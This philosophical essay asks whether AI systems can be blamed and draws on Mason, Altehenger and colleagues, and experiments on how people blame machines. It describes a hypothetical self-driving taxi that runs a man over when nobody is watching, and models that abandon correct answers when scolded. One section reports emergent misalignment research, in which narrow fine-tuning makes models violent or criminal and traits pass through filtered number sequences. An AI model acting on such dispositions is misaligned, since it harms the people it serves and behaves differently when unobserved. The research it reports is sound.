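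Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions about itself, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model acted before the training. A promise is more than a prediction, because someone who knows she is unreliable can still promise to be on time and then set two alarms. An AI agent can do the equivalent only if something it writes or decides now will affect what it does later. A note it writes to itself is therefore a better candidate for a lasting response of its own than a change of tone, which ends with the session, or retraining, which others carry out.

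### Who can be asked for an answer

Even a system that recognised wrongs and changed its ways might not be something anyone can demand an answer from. In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, Smith and Vickers (2021) draw on Strawson and adopt Pamela Hieronymi's view that membership of a moral community depends on the capacities that are ordinary among its actual members. In ours, these include being able to feel attitudes such as resentment, understand them as demands for better treatment, and respond to them. Smith and Vickers conclude that "weak AI", which imitates human behaviour but has no inner life, is exempt from blame, however convincing it is. Blaming it would be like blaming a coffee table for a bruised knee. "Strong AI", which has an inner life, could be responsible if that life included the right emotions.

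They consider the objection that weak AIs might become so common that their capacities would count as ordinary. They reply that if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, we still wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder. That is surely correct, but it suggests that statistics matter less to their view than its name implies. We exempt small children because of what they cannot do, however many of them there are. Their case for excluding weak AI depends instead on the claim that emotions are part of the attitudes on which Strawson's kind of responsibility rests.

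Smith and Vickers admit that we can't look inside an AI system to check for emotions, but add that we can't look inside our neighbours either. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because our neighbours have brains like ours and learned to say sorry in much the way we did, so their words and behaviour are better evidence of feeling than a model's are. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, avoids the problem by arguing that sophisticated systems could be fitting objects of reactive attitudes without being conscious. His example is love, though, and ordinary blame requires more of its target than love does, since we can love a baby who has no idea what we want from it.

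*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) gives a different argument for exclusion. It uses Stephen Darwall's example of a man standing on your foot. You have the authority to demand that he move, without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he did. In making the demand, you treat him as someone who can recognise that authority and who has the same authority over you. The paper argues that current chatbots cannot recognise anyone's authority, and that we therefore fail to respect ourselves when we treat them as equals, just as Roman senators would have debased themselves by deferring to Incitatus, the horse that Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul.

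They apply this to complaints. A customer whose train was cancelled wants a refund, but she also wants someone to acknowledge that the company let her down, and the acknowledgement is worthless unless it is sincere. A chatbot could offer the same refund as a sympathetic clerk, in the same words, without sincerely acknowledging the failure. On their view, the daughter should not direct her complaint to the heating agent, because she would be granting it a status it cannot grant her in return.

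It is less clear that she would be demeaning herself. JoJo does not recognise his prisoner's authority either, and she loses no dignity by demanding that he admit what he did. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that JoJo, unlike a chatbot, is at least a moral agent. Their argument would then depend on the premise that chatbots have no moral attitudes, which they base on the dominant view that language models have no beliefs, no emotions and arguably no psychology at all. That view is more secure for emotions than for beliefs. Magnus and colleagues, who also think that chatbots can't apologise, mention that Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have somewhat belief-like states.

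Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where other people can challenge you, sanction you and make you live with the consequences. On this view, capacities are irrelevant, and when people talk with language models, only the people occupy such positions. Reporting its own faults, however accurately, would not make a model answerable for them. If Fenoglio is right, none of the experiments on admitting fault could show that a model belongs to the moral community.

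But he leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position of this kind. Companies already have one, since people can sue and fine them. To answer blame, an AI system seems to need both such a position and an understanding of the complaint. Suppose a city let the daughter challenge the heating agent at a hearing and collect damages from an account in the agent's name. If the agent had no idea why she was there, the hearing would hold it to account only in form. Even an agent that understood her perfectly would be poorly placed to answer her if the landlord could delete it the next morning.

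### Accepting blame for an accident

Mason's third kind of blameworthiness, extended blameworthiness, applies when a relationship calls for a person to accept blame even though she was not at fault. Perdita, who lost her friend's necklace, could truthfully say she had been careful enough, but Mason thinks she should accept her friend's blame anyway. Carlsson explains that this "should" means only that people who want close relationships have to be willing to take responsibility in this way, and that it is not a moral "should". Mason extends the idea to people who try hard to do well by Morality but act on a bad motive or an implicit bias. She calls their agency ambiguous because they did not choose to act as they did, but the act came from their own psychology and nothing obviously blocked their agency.

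Carlsson doubts that this is a separate kind of blameworthiness. If remorse fits what Perdita did, she is blameworthy in the ordinary way, and if it doesn't, the friendship gives her the wrong kind of reason to feel it. He also finds it harsh to expect remorse for an honest accident. Perdita could apologise, say how sad she is and offer to make up for the loss.

Mason does not apply this idea to machines, but chatbots already produce the words for it. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon and got one about a tall, lean man. When the user asked why the surgeon was a man, Gemini attributed the choice to "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised. This closely resembles Mason's example of implicit bias, since the user had not asked for a man and the choice came from tendencies Gemini had picked up in training. If models are agents at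 all, much of what they do may be ambiguous in this sense.

Perdita, however, accepts blame for the sake of a particular friend, though she could have defended herself. Gemini had no friendship to protect, and a model that accepts blame from anyone who complains has not taken responsibility for anything in particular.

A long-term assistant would be a better candidate. Suppose it has organised the daughter's life for three years, remembers all of it, and loses the only recording of her mother's voice despite taking every reasonable precaution. It could choose not to use those precautions as an excuse, search every backup, tell her plainly what it had lost, and take more care of her other recordings from then on without being reminded. Apart from the sadness, this is most of what Carlsson suggests for Perdita. But if Perdita spends a weekend searching or pays for a new necklace, she gives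 up her own time or money, whereas the assistant's search uses electricity that the daughter probably pays for. The daughter may still find its efforts comforting. But Mason's reason for accepting blame is that close relationships require both people to be emotionally invested, and if nothing matters to the assistant, only the daughter is invested.

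## Is detached blame fitting for an AI system?

An AI system that cannot answer blame may still be open to detached blame, which doesn't require an answer. But if the heating agent was only a hazard, the tenant's daughter would be mistaken to condemn it, just as she would be mistaken to feel contempt for a flood that ruined a house. Mason holds that detached blame needs an agent whose bad attitudes are its own, and that even then a damaging history can weaken the blame. Mason doesn't apply either point to machines, and both raise difficulties for blaming something that a company built and trained.

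### The ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, make the strongest case that an AI system can have a bad will. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis is a human being who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night, on a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He cannot drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal, has learned the same lessons and has the same information, including that nobody is watching. It also runs the man over.

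Travis is plainly ruthless, and his act is attributable to him in Watson's sense because it reveals something bad about him. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of Tesber, since it is just as indifferent to the man in the road.

The obvious reply is that Tesber is indifferent only in the way a kettle is. To answer it, Altehenger and colleagues adopt an account of caring from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*. To care about something is to have an intrinsic desire for it, which means wanting it for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something wrong or bad explains it, or if the lack of a desire for something right or good explains it. The argument about Tesber then has four steps:

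1. Systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
2. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, or any other desire for what is right that would bear on the situation.
3. The lack of that desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
4. Tesber's act therefore shows a lack of good will, and Tesber is blameworthy for it.

Step 2 follows from the description of the case, because profit is the only thing Tesber wants for its own sake while it is on the road. Steps 1 and 3 need more support.

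### Can a taxi want anything?

For step 1, Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire. On the standard functionalist theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber does whatever it represents as profitable, so it seems to want profit. They argue that these representations can count as beliefs even though Tesber cannot put them into words, because requiring words would also deny desires to babies, most animals and people with severe aphasia. On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. Evolution and learning give animals such states, and design or learning could give them to a machine.

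Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold a reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Her smile strengthens the link in his brain between what he saw and what he did, so he is more likely to respond that way next time. On the reward theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because smiles have this effect on his learning. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement in much the same way. If representing a profit strengthens the processes in Tesber that led to the profit, then on this theory Tesber wants profit.

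The theory least favourable to machine desires treats desires as dispositions to have feelings, such as pleasure. Altehenger and colleagues answer that nobody knows which physical or functional properties produce feelings, so we cannot rule out machine desires even on this theory.

This argument works well for Tesber but less well for the heating agent. According to Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, a desire belongs to a system that learns from reward, and Tesber is still learning. Reward shaped the heating agent's tendencies during training, but the finished agent may no longer respond to reward at all. If so, it would have desires on the functionalist theory but perhaps not on the reward theory.

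### Explaining an act by what is missing

According to step 3, something absent explains what Tesber did. Altehenger and colleagues borrow an example from Arpaly and Schroeder to show when such explanations work. We can say that the crops failed because the rains did not come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain a bad harvest that way. The lack of rain explains it because the rains could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have acquired one in training, and it would then have stopped the car.

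The same condition helps Altehenger and colleagues answer the objection that their view makes too many creatures blameworthy. Toddlers and dogs also lack desires for what is right, but biology prevents them from acquiring sophisticated moral desires, so this lack doesn't explain what they do. Altehenger and colleagues add that it would not be so bad if toddlers did turn out to be blameworthy in this limited sense.

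The condition gives strange results in other cases. Suppose a murderer was born with a severe brain abnormality that made him incapable of ever caring about anyone. Under the condition, his lack of concern would not explain his murders, so he would escape even this mild kind of blame. Yet Altehenger and colleagues, in defence of blaming Travis, point out that many prominent philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in this sense. The condition also implies that a robot lawnmower that learned to finish quickly by driving over hedgehogs might be blameworthy, because its programmer could easily have made it avoid them. Whether an agent has a bad will should not depend so heavily on how easily someone else could have improved it.

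Altehenger and colleagues could loosen the condition, perhaps by requiring only that the agent would have acted differently if it had cared. But they would then have to find another way to exempt dogs and toddlers, or accept that they are blameworthy too.

### Disapproval without contempt

Altehenger and colleagues defend a mild response they call attributability blame. It combines a negative judgement of the agent with disapproval of what it did, without anger, resentment or indignation. Like Mason's detached blame, it involves no demand on the wrongdoer. But detached blame can also include fury and contempt, and the argument about Tesber supports only disapproval.

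Some people find it absurd to blame a taxi. Altehenger and colleagues reply that they are not saying Tesber deserves punishment or any other harsh treatment. If the conclusion still seems absurd, they say, then either a serious account of blameworthiness or some very influential theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. Talbert and Angela Smith think attributability is the only kind of responsibility. Combined with the argument about Tesber, their view would imply that the taxi is blameworthy in every sense. Altehenger and colleagues reject the combination because they find that so implausible.

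A more serious difficulty is that Mason counts an attitude as the agent's own only if it stems from the agent's evaluative judgements. Altehenger and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that AI systems can make such judgements, so Tesber could be blameworthy on their account without having any attitude that Mason would count as its own.

They mention one way to close this gap. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argued in 2023 that some decision-making algorithms tend to treat certain things as having evaluative significance, and that resentment can be a fitting response to these algorithms. Language models may be better candidates than taxis here. Model A, the heating agent, condemns its own conduct when it reviews the record, and gives reasons for its evaluative verdicts. If those verdicts express judgements the model really makes, it is closer than Tesber to meeting Mason's condition.

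### Whose intentions are they?

Keshet denies that a language model makes judgements or has intentions of its own. He thinks that its sentences, like a thermometer's readings, have only "derived intentionality", meaning they are about something only because people interpret them that way. He also argues that a responsible agent must be able to regard her actions as her own, and that models cannot do this. Harm that someone causes during an epileptic seizure, for example, comes from her body but doesn't express anything she was committed to.

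If Keshet is right, the heating agent is in the same category as the flood, and detached blame fits it no better than ordinary blame does. But part of his argument concerns a richer kind of responsibility than detached blame requires. He says that a responsible agent can answer for an action, justify it or repudiate it, which is a much more natural requirement for blame that seeks an answer than for blame that doesn't. His claim about meaning is a more serious objection to detached blame, because an agent can hardly disregard the tenants if nothing in it is about them.

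Keshet's dispute with Altehenger and colleagues is largely about where meaning can come from. They allow that a designer's intentions can give a machine's states the functions that make them desires, while Keshet treats meaning that comes from outside a system as merely derived. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if design could not provide the right functions, an android with the same dispositions and information processing as a human would have no desires. They find this unacceptable, but Keshet could accept it.

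Tesber's ability to learn makes Keshet's position harder to defend. Tesber learned from experience, without being told, that it could profitably break the rules on an empty road. Its representation that nobody is watching affects how it drives, whether or not a human interprets that representation. Keshet can still say that the representation means nothing to Tesber, but he would then need to explain what it lacks, and not just say that human thoughts have it.

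Keshet also appeals to what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. He argues that a model that learns only from text connects words with other words, not with the world, and that models with image or audio input still rely mostly on text. This objection is stronger against a chatbot than against the heating agent. The heating agent reads thermometers and controls a boiler, so its use of "cold" has at least some connection with cold rooms.

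According to Keshet, even compatibilists, who think free will can coexist with determinism, should deny that models have free will, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour rather than reasons. But a system could respond to reasons through a statistical process. Tests by Libert and colleagues give each side some support, since the models responded to morally important changes in a case but also to mere rewording. Functionalists have good grounds for attributing some attitudes to such models, but they should be careful about which ones.

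### Training as a formative history

Even if an AI system has attitudes, its history might prevent us from blaming it for them. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would still not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. As Altehenger and colleagues present the argument, a robot is like a manipulated person because engineers choose its goals and values and it cannot shed them.

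Altehenger and colleagues reply that an agent can be ruthless even if it had no control over how it became that way. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis the way he is, it might be unfair to punish him, but running the man over would still be ruthless. They also point out that a robot can acquire new desires by learning, much as people do after starting life with inborn ones. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues similarly that how a person acquires her values is largely irrelevant to her responsibility.

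Mason disagrees, since she thinks blame gives way to the objective attitude when a history has damaged someone, as it does for the poisoned husband. If every known cause of behavior had this effect, no AI system could be a fitting target of detached blame at full strength, because training helps explain everything such a system does. But Mason counts only some histories as damaging, so we have to ask whether training is an ordinary history or a kind of damage.

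There is some reason to regard training as ordinary, since it gives a model its good dispositions as well as its bad ones, as an upbringing does for a person. If training excused the heating agent for neglecting the tenant, it would also remove any credit for the nights when the agent kept her warm. On this reading, we could condemn the agent in the detached way regardless of where its priorities came from.

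We can say that training damaged a system only if we have some idea of what the undamaged system would have been like. We can imagine Robert Harris having a normal childhood. But a language model without any training is a network of random numbers, with no natural course of development for training to interrupt.

Mason could not want her theory to count a model as damaged whenever it turns out worse than its developer intended, because a murderous model could then count as healthy. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a combat drone whose only desire in combat is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets. If its makers wanted exactly that, the drone would be healthy by this standard, and a fault in training that left it gentle would count as damage.

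Another standard is what the system used to be like. This works only if the system was once better, which may never have been true of the heating agent. It would put the agent at a strange disadvantage, since we would blame a system that had always neglected tenants more than one that began neglecting them after a botched update.

Agule, in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, offers an alternative to Mason's retreat from blame. He argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting responses to wrongdoers with bad histories, but conflict with each other. If so, pity may explain our reluctance to condemn Harris better than doubts about his agency do. AI systems could help us separate these explanations. Harris suffered terribly as a child, but a model that feels nothing has not suffered in training. If we still think such a model deserves less blame when it has been badly trained, pity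 cannot be the reason.

### A model before and after

In emergent misalignment, a small amount of further training (fine-tuning) on a narrow task makes a well-behaved model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers can keep copies of the model from before and after, so this is one of the few cases in which "what the system used to be like" has a definite meaning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original experiment, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. They gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers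 presented the same code as material for a security course.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked two versions of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

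*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect as training them on insecure code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, without showing the models any examples, also produced the effect. Of the patterns of internal activity that had become stronger, the most influential was one the researchers named the "toxic persona", which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behaviour.

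Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to represent many characters, including bad ones, from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers then makes the bad ones more prominent. Later work supports this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and agents who do harm. Nadaf found a shared "persona" pattern in an open 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of bad answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

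On this evidence, the insecure code strengthened a character that the model could already play, rather than adding a new one. This is closer to the ordinary reading. The case resembles that of a man who grew up on stories about both heroes and gangsters and then took a job with the gangsters. We would blame him without supposing that the job had injured him.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide the best evidence for the damage reading. They propose that the training also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. They had models from four families play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality ten times as each one. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% before the extra training to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure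 code. A measure of how consistently the models repeated their answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, which suggests that fine-tuning on either kind of code caused much of the instability.

Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the misaligned models had not simply become less capable. The misaligned models also kept rating care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when playing toxic characters.

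This is close to what Mason means by damage, because if a model can no longer hold a steady outlook, we have some reason to doubt that it is fully an agent. But the experiment mostly tested how well models play other people, and someone who is poor at playing roles can still have firm convictions. Costa and Vicente also think that a model can shift toward a darker character while losing its ability to maintain characters. If so, the same model would be both morally worse and less of an agent, and on Mason's account we should respond with some detached blame and some of the objective attitude.

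Schreiber and Goldstein's results also seem to suggest damage. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both runs. When it appeared, the model had already learned most of the coding task. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, which the researchers consider consistent with the erosion of something already there. Erosion implies a better earlier state, but training produced that state too. The state also cannot come only from safety training, because Wang and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o without any safety training were about as susceptible to fine-tuning on bad answers.

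A single diagnosis may not fit every case. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour can differ substantially in the kinds of bad behaviour they show. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict how badly it will answer particular questions afterwards. So even a change that looks like an injury depends partly on what the model was like before.

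### Easily made and easily undone

Emergent misalignment is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels by the end of the training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found low rates of misalignment after most kinds of corrective training, whatever had caused it.

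Other results are less encouraging. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that about 40 good examples could correct a model and make it resist attempts to turn it bad again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the corrected model again. Methods that avoid retraining also tend to be less thorough. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting a misaligned model's internal activity while it was running reduced its rate of bad answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a model's network after the bad training, and none removed the disposition.

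An attitude that 120 examples of tidy code can remove may never have been the model's own, as Mason would say of contempt that a hypnotist had implanted. By the same reasoning, the model's original decency may not have been its own either, since 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to remove it. There would then be little reason to regard the polite version as the model's true self and the violent one as damaged, and the model would have no settled will for anyone to praise or condemn.

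Altehenger and colleagues have to treat the same fact in the opposite way. For them, the lack of a good desire explains a harmful act only if the system could easily have had that desire, so the less training it would take to make the system care, the more clearly they can blame it for not caring. On Mason's account, such an easy change is a reason to doubt that the system is much of an agent. Her view seems better, because we usually learn more about someone from the attitudes that survive a little contrary experience than from those that don't.

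*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a history that is even more like poisoning. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, although its training data contained only harmless-looking numbers.

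Suppose the teacher and student models hold the same attitudes equally firmly, and each turns off a tenant's heating. The teacher acquired its disposition from examples of bad work, while the student acquired it from numbers that gave it no reason to behave worse. Mason's comparison with the poisoned husband suggests we should blame the student less, but it is hard to see why when there is no suffering to pity. If anything justified blaming them differently, it would be a difference in how well each can now hold a steady outlook. Costa and Vicente's questionnaires could test part of that directly, without anyone needing to know how either model was trained.

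## What does blaming an AI system achieve?

Whether a system is blameworthy and whether anyone has a reason to blame it are separate questions, and the answer might be yes to either one and no to the other. Whether a system is blameworthy depends on whether blame fits it, which depends partly on whether it has a quality of will at all. Whether to blame it also depends on what the blame would accomplish. For example, the tenant's daughter could be right to find the heating agent contemptible and still do better to spend the evening at the hospital with her mother than to spend it blaming the agent.

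In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming people does several useful things. If blaming AI systems would still do enough of them, they argue, we have a "pro tanto" reason to blame those systems, which is a reason that others may outweigh. Their argument concerns systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with goals, some representation of their surroundings, and the ability to act on both. They accept that blame would be fully appropriate only if the system were also blameworthy.

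Good effects can't make blame fitting. An employee whose promotion depends on laughing at her boss's jokes has a reason to laugh, but that doesn't make the jokes any funnier. Still, we usually avoid blaming the innocent because it is unfair to hurt them, and Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can hurt an AI system, so they suggest that a poor fit might matter less there. If it can't hurt the system, blaming one that didn't deserve it would be a mistake but not an injustice to it.

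### Which benefits depend on an answer

Some people value blame as retribution, because it gives the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges reject this, since they see nothing good in itself about a guilty party being harmed. Even someone who disagrees with them would gain little by blaming an AI system. A rebuke doesn't hurt something without feelings, and although Altehenger and Menges think AI systems can have desires, they see no reason to suppose that blame generally frustrates those desires. Retribution needs a target that can suffer, so neither ordinary nor detached blame would achieve it against an unfeeling system, even one that could answer the blame well.

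Blame can also change how the wrongdoer behaves, if the wrongdoer registers it and adjusts. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways an AI system might do this. It could alert a human supervisor, who would review the complaints and change its priorities, or it could learn from the complaints directly after training on a large database of blame. They think machines might even learn from blame better than people do, because a system that has learned its lesson will not give in to weakness of will, and a well-programmed one will not start blaming somebody else. This seems optimistic, since a system that learned from every rebuke would also learn from undeserved ones. Some of the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested gave up correct answers when users scolded them.

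Blame can change an AI system's behaviour only if the system responds to it, but the system need not acknowledge that it did wrong. Ordinary blame would suit a system that changed because it recognised that it had done wrong. For any other system, negative feedback such as a "bad" rating would work as well as ordinary or detached blame.

Moral conversation is the benefit of blame that most clearly depends on a reply. If a friend tells a mean joke about us and we blame her, she can explain herself, find out how it felt, and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems, including ChatGPT, can do this, because these systems cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions and may not be able to ask for forgiveness. Ordinary blame would then fail to start a conversation with the system. But people also learn something about morality by discussing the wrongs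 of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who will never reply. Detached blame is enough for the tenants to discuss the heating agent in the same way and work out what they want from any caretaker.

Protest doesn't need an answer either. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By protesting, the pedestrians make clear to themselves and to one another that their safety matters, whether or not the car can understand them. Altehenger and Menges cite Talbert, who thinks that such protest is largely for the protester and his fellow sufferers. Detached blame would therefore be enough for this kind of protest.

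Signalling is closest to Mason's own explanation of why detached blame is worthwhile. Suppose a robot waiter serves white customers first. A diner who reacts angrily shows the people it passed over that she is on their side, and shows everyone else what she values. Because such reactions are nearly automatic and hard to fake, both groups learn something reliable about her, regardless of how or whether the robot replies.

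Altehenger and Menges add another function, taken from Scanlon: blame lets us adjust our relationships with those who fall below the standards we expect. In their example, a household relies on an AI system to plan its staff rota. The system begins to neglect the rota to search for bargains, so the users stop relying on it and order another. This adjustment doesn't require the system to answer, but it isn't obviously blame. People also stop relying on a bathroom scale that gives a different weight every time. Unless the users also think badly of the system, they have taken only Strawson's objective attitude towards it.

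Detached blame generally seems most useful where the system itself matters least. The diner could show the same solidarity by condemning the restaurant, and the pedestrians could protest against the carmaker. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports the philosopher Trystan Goetze's stronger view that "blame without a responsible subject is merely shouting into the void". That is too strong when other people are listening, but what they learn from the blame depends on what they believe about its target. If everyone in the restaurant thought the robot was no more an agent than a dishwashing machine, the diner's anger would mostly tell them that she was confused. So it matters whether people think machines can be blamed.

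### How people blame machines

Many people do blame AI systems. Some of the earlier evidence comes from *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), in which 347 people read about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, but uses it anyway. In one version, Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". In another, it has all these concepts and forms hypotheses about what people think. In a third, it also has something like emotions. Half the participants read that many people fell ill, and the other half read that nobody did.

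Participants rated how much blame the robot deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two, and were much less inclined to agree that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. Neither the emotions nor the outcome made a significant difference. This pattern fits Mason's view, which also ties blame to what an agent understands. The results suggest that people will blame a machine even if it lacks the capacity for something like remorse, though the participants may not have had in mind the kind of blame meant to elicit remorse.

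Researchers disagreed at first about whether machines get more blame than people. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which almost 5,000 people considered accidents where a human and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six crash stories in which the driver was either always a human or always a machine, and those who read about machines assigned more blame. These results are compatible, since people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but still expect more of a human who shares the driving with it.

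Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, studied how people blame humans and machines that act independently but contribute to the same harm. Across three studies, 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which the agents followed or broke the relevant norms. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents more for breaking a norm, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less, whichever was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

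That may not hold when one agent instructs the other. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people rated each agent's blame from 0 to 100 in stories about hacked bank accounts. When a user asked an AI system only to make money and the system decided to hack the accounts, people rated the system's blame at about 78 and the user's at 45. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the system's blame at 47 and the user's at 87. People blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack, they rated the human's blame at about 94, compared with about 74 for an AI that made the same choice in the comparable experiment.

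*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about unintended harm: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI system, and the system itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault at least once, but it received fault in only about a quarter of the individual verdicts.

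These studies show that many people, but far from all, blame AI systems, at least when researchers offer that as an option. If a diner shouted at the robot waiter, probably only some of the other diners would understand why.

### The wish to punish

People also want to punish machines, even when they doubt that it would do much good. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human being. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54. They tended to deny that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution, though they thought punishment might reform it.

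Reform was the one benefit of punishing machines that participants generally believed in, but it does not seem to explain why they wanted to punish them. Participants who expected reform were no keener on punishment than the rest, whereas those who expected deterrence or retribution were keener.

Ungless and colleagues describe an older experiment that gives a similar impression. When a computer program cheated people out of a fair share of some money, they gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

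Punishing a machine also seems to be less satisfying than punishing a person. Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt less sense of justice afterwards than people who had punished a human. Ungless and colleagues worry about such a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel that nobody has put things right even after the law has punished a machine, or a human in its place.

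### Condemnation or a demand?

None of these experiments separates a demand for acknowledgement from mere condemnation. Participants typically rate how much blame an agent deserves, or divide up the fault. Someone who gives the bank-hacking system 78 out of 100 might want it to admit what it did, or might just despise it. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors about legal fault, which they explained in terms of carelessness, causation and foreseeability, so a juror could assign it without feeling anything toward the system.

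Eng and Yam come nearest to testing whether people want an answer from a machine. One of their studies tested two explanations of why punishing machines is less satisfying, one based on punishment as communication and the other on punishment as retribution. Communication is close to ordinary blame, because it needs somebody to receive the message. But people can send a message such as "we don't tolerate this" without seeking an admission, and being dissatisfied with a punishment is different from wanting an answer. Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021) studied reactions to a robot that admits its wrongdoing. People who watched it on video were sometimes willing to punish it, while those who met it in a laboratory wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. The researchers connect the willingness to punish with the robot's apparent lack of emotion. These findings don't show whether anybody had wanted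 the admission.

We don't know whether people direct ordinary blame, detached blame, or both of Mason's kinds at AI systems, or whether an apology from a system would give them what they want. A company that improves its products' apologies may be meeting a real demand, or it may be responding to people who want nothing from the system.

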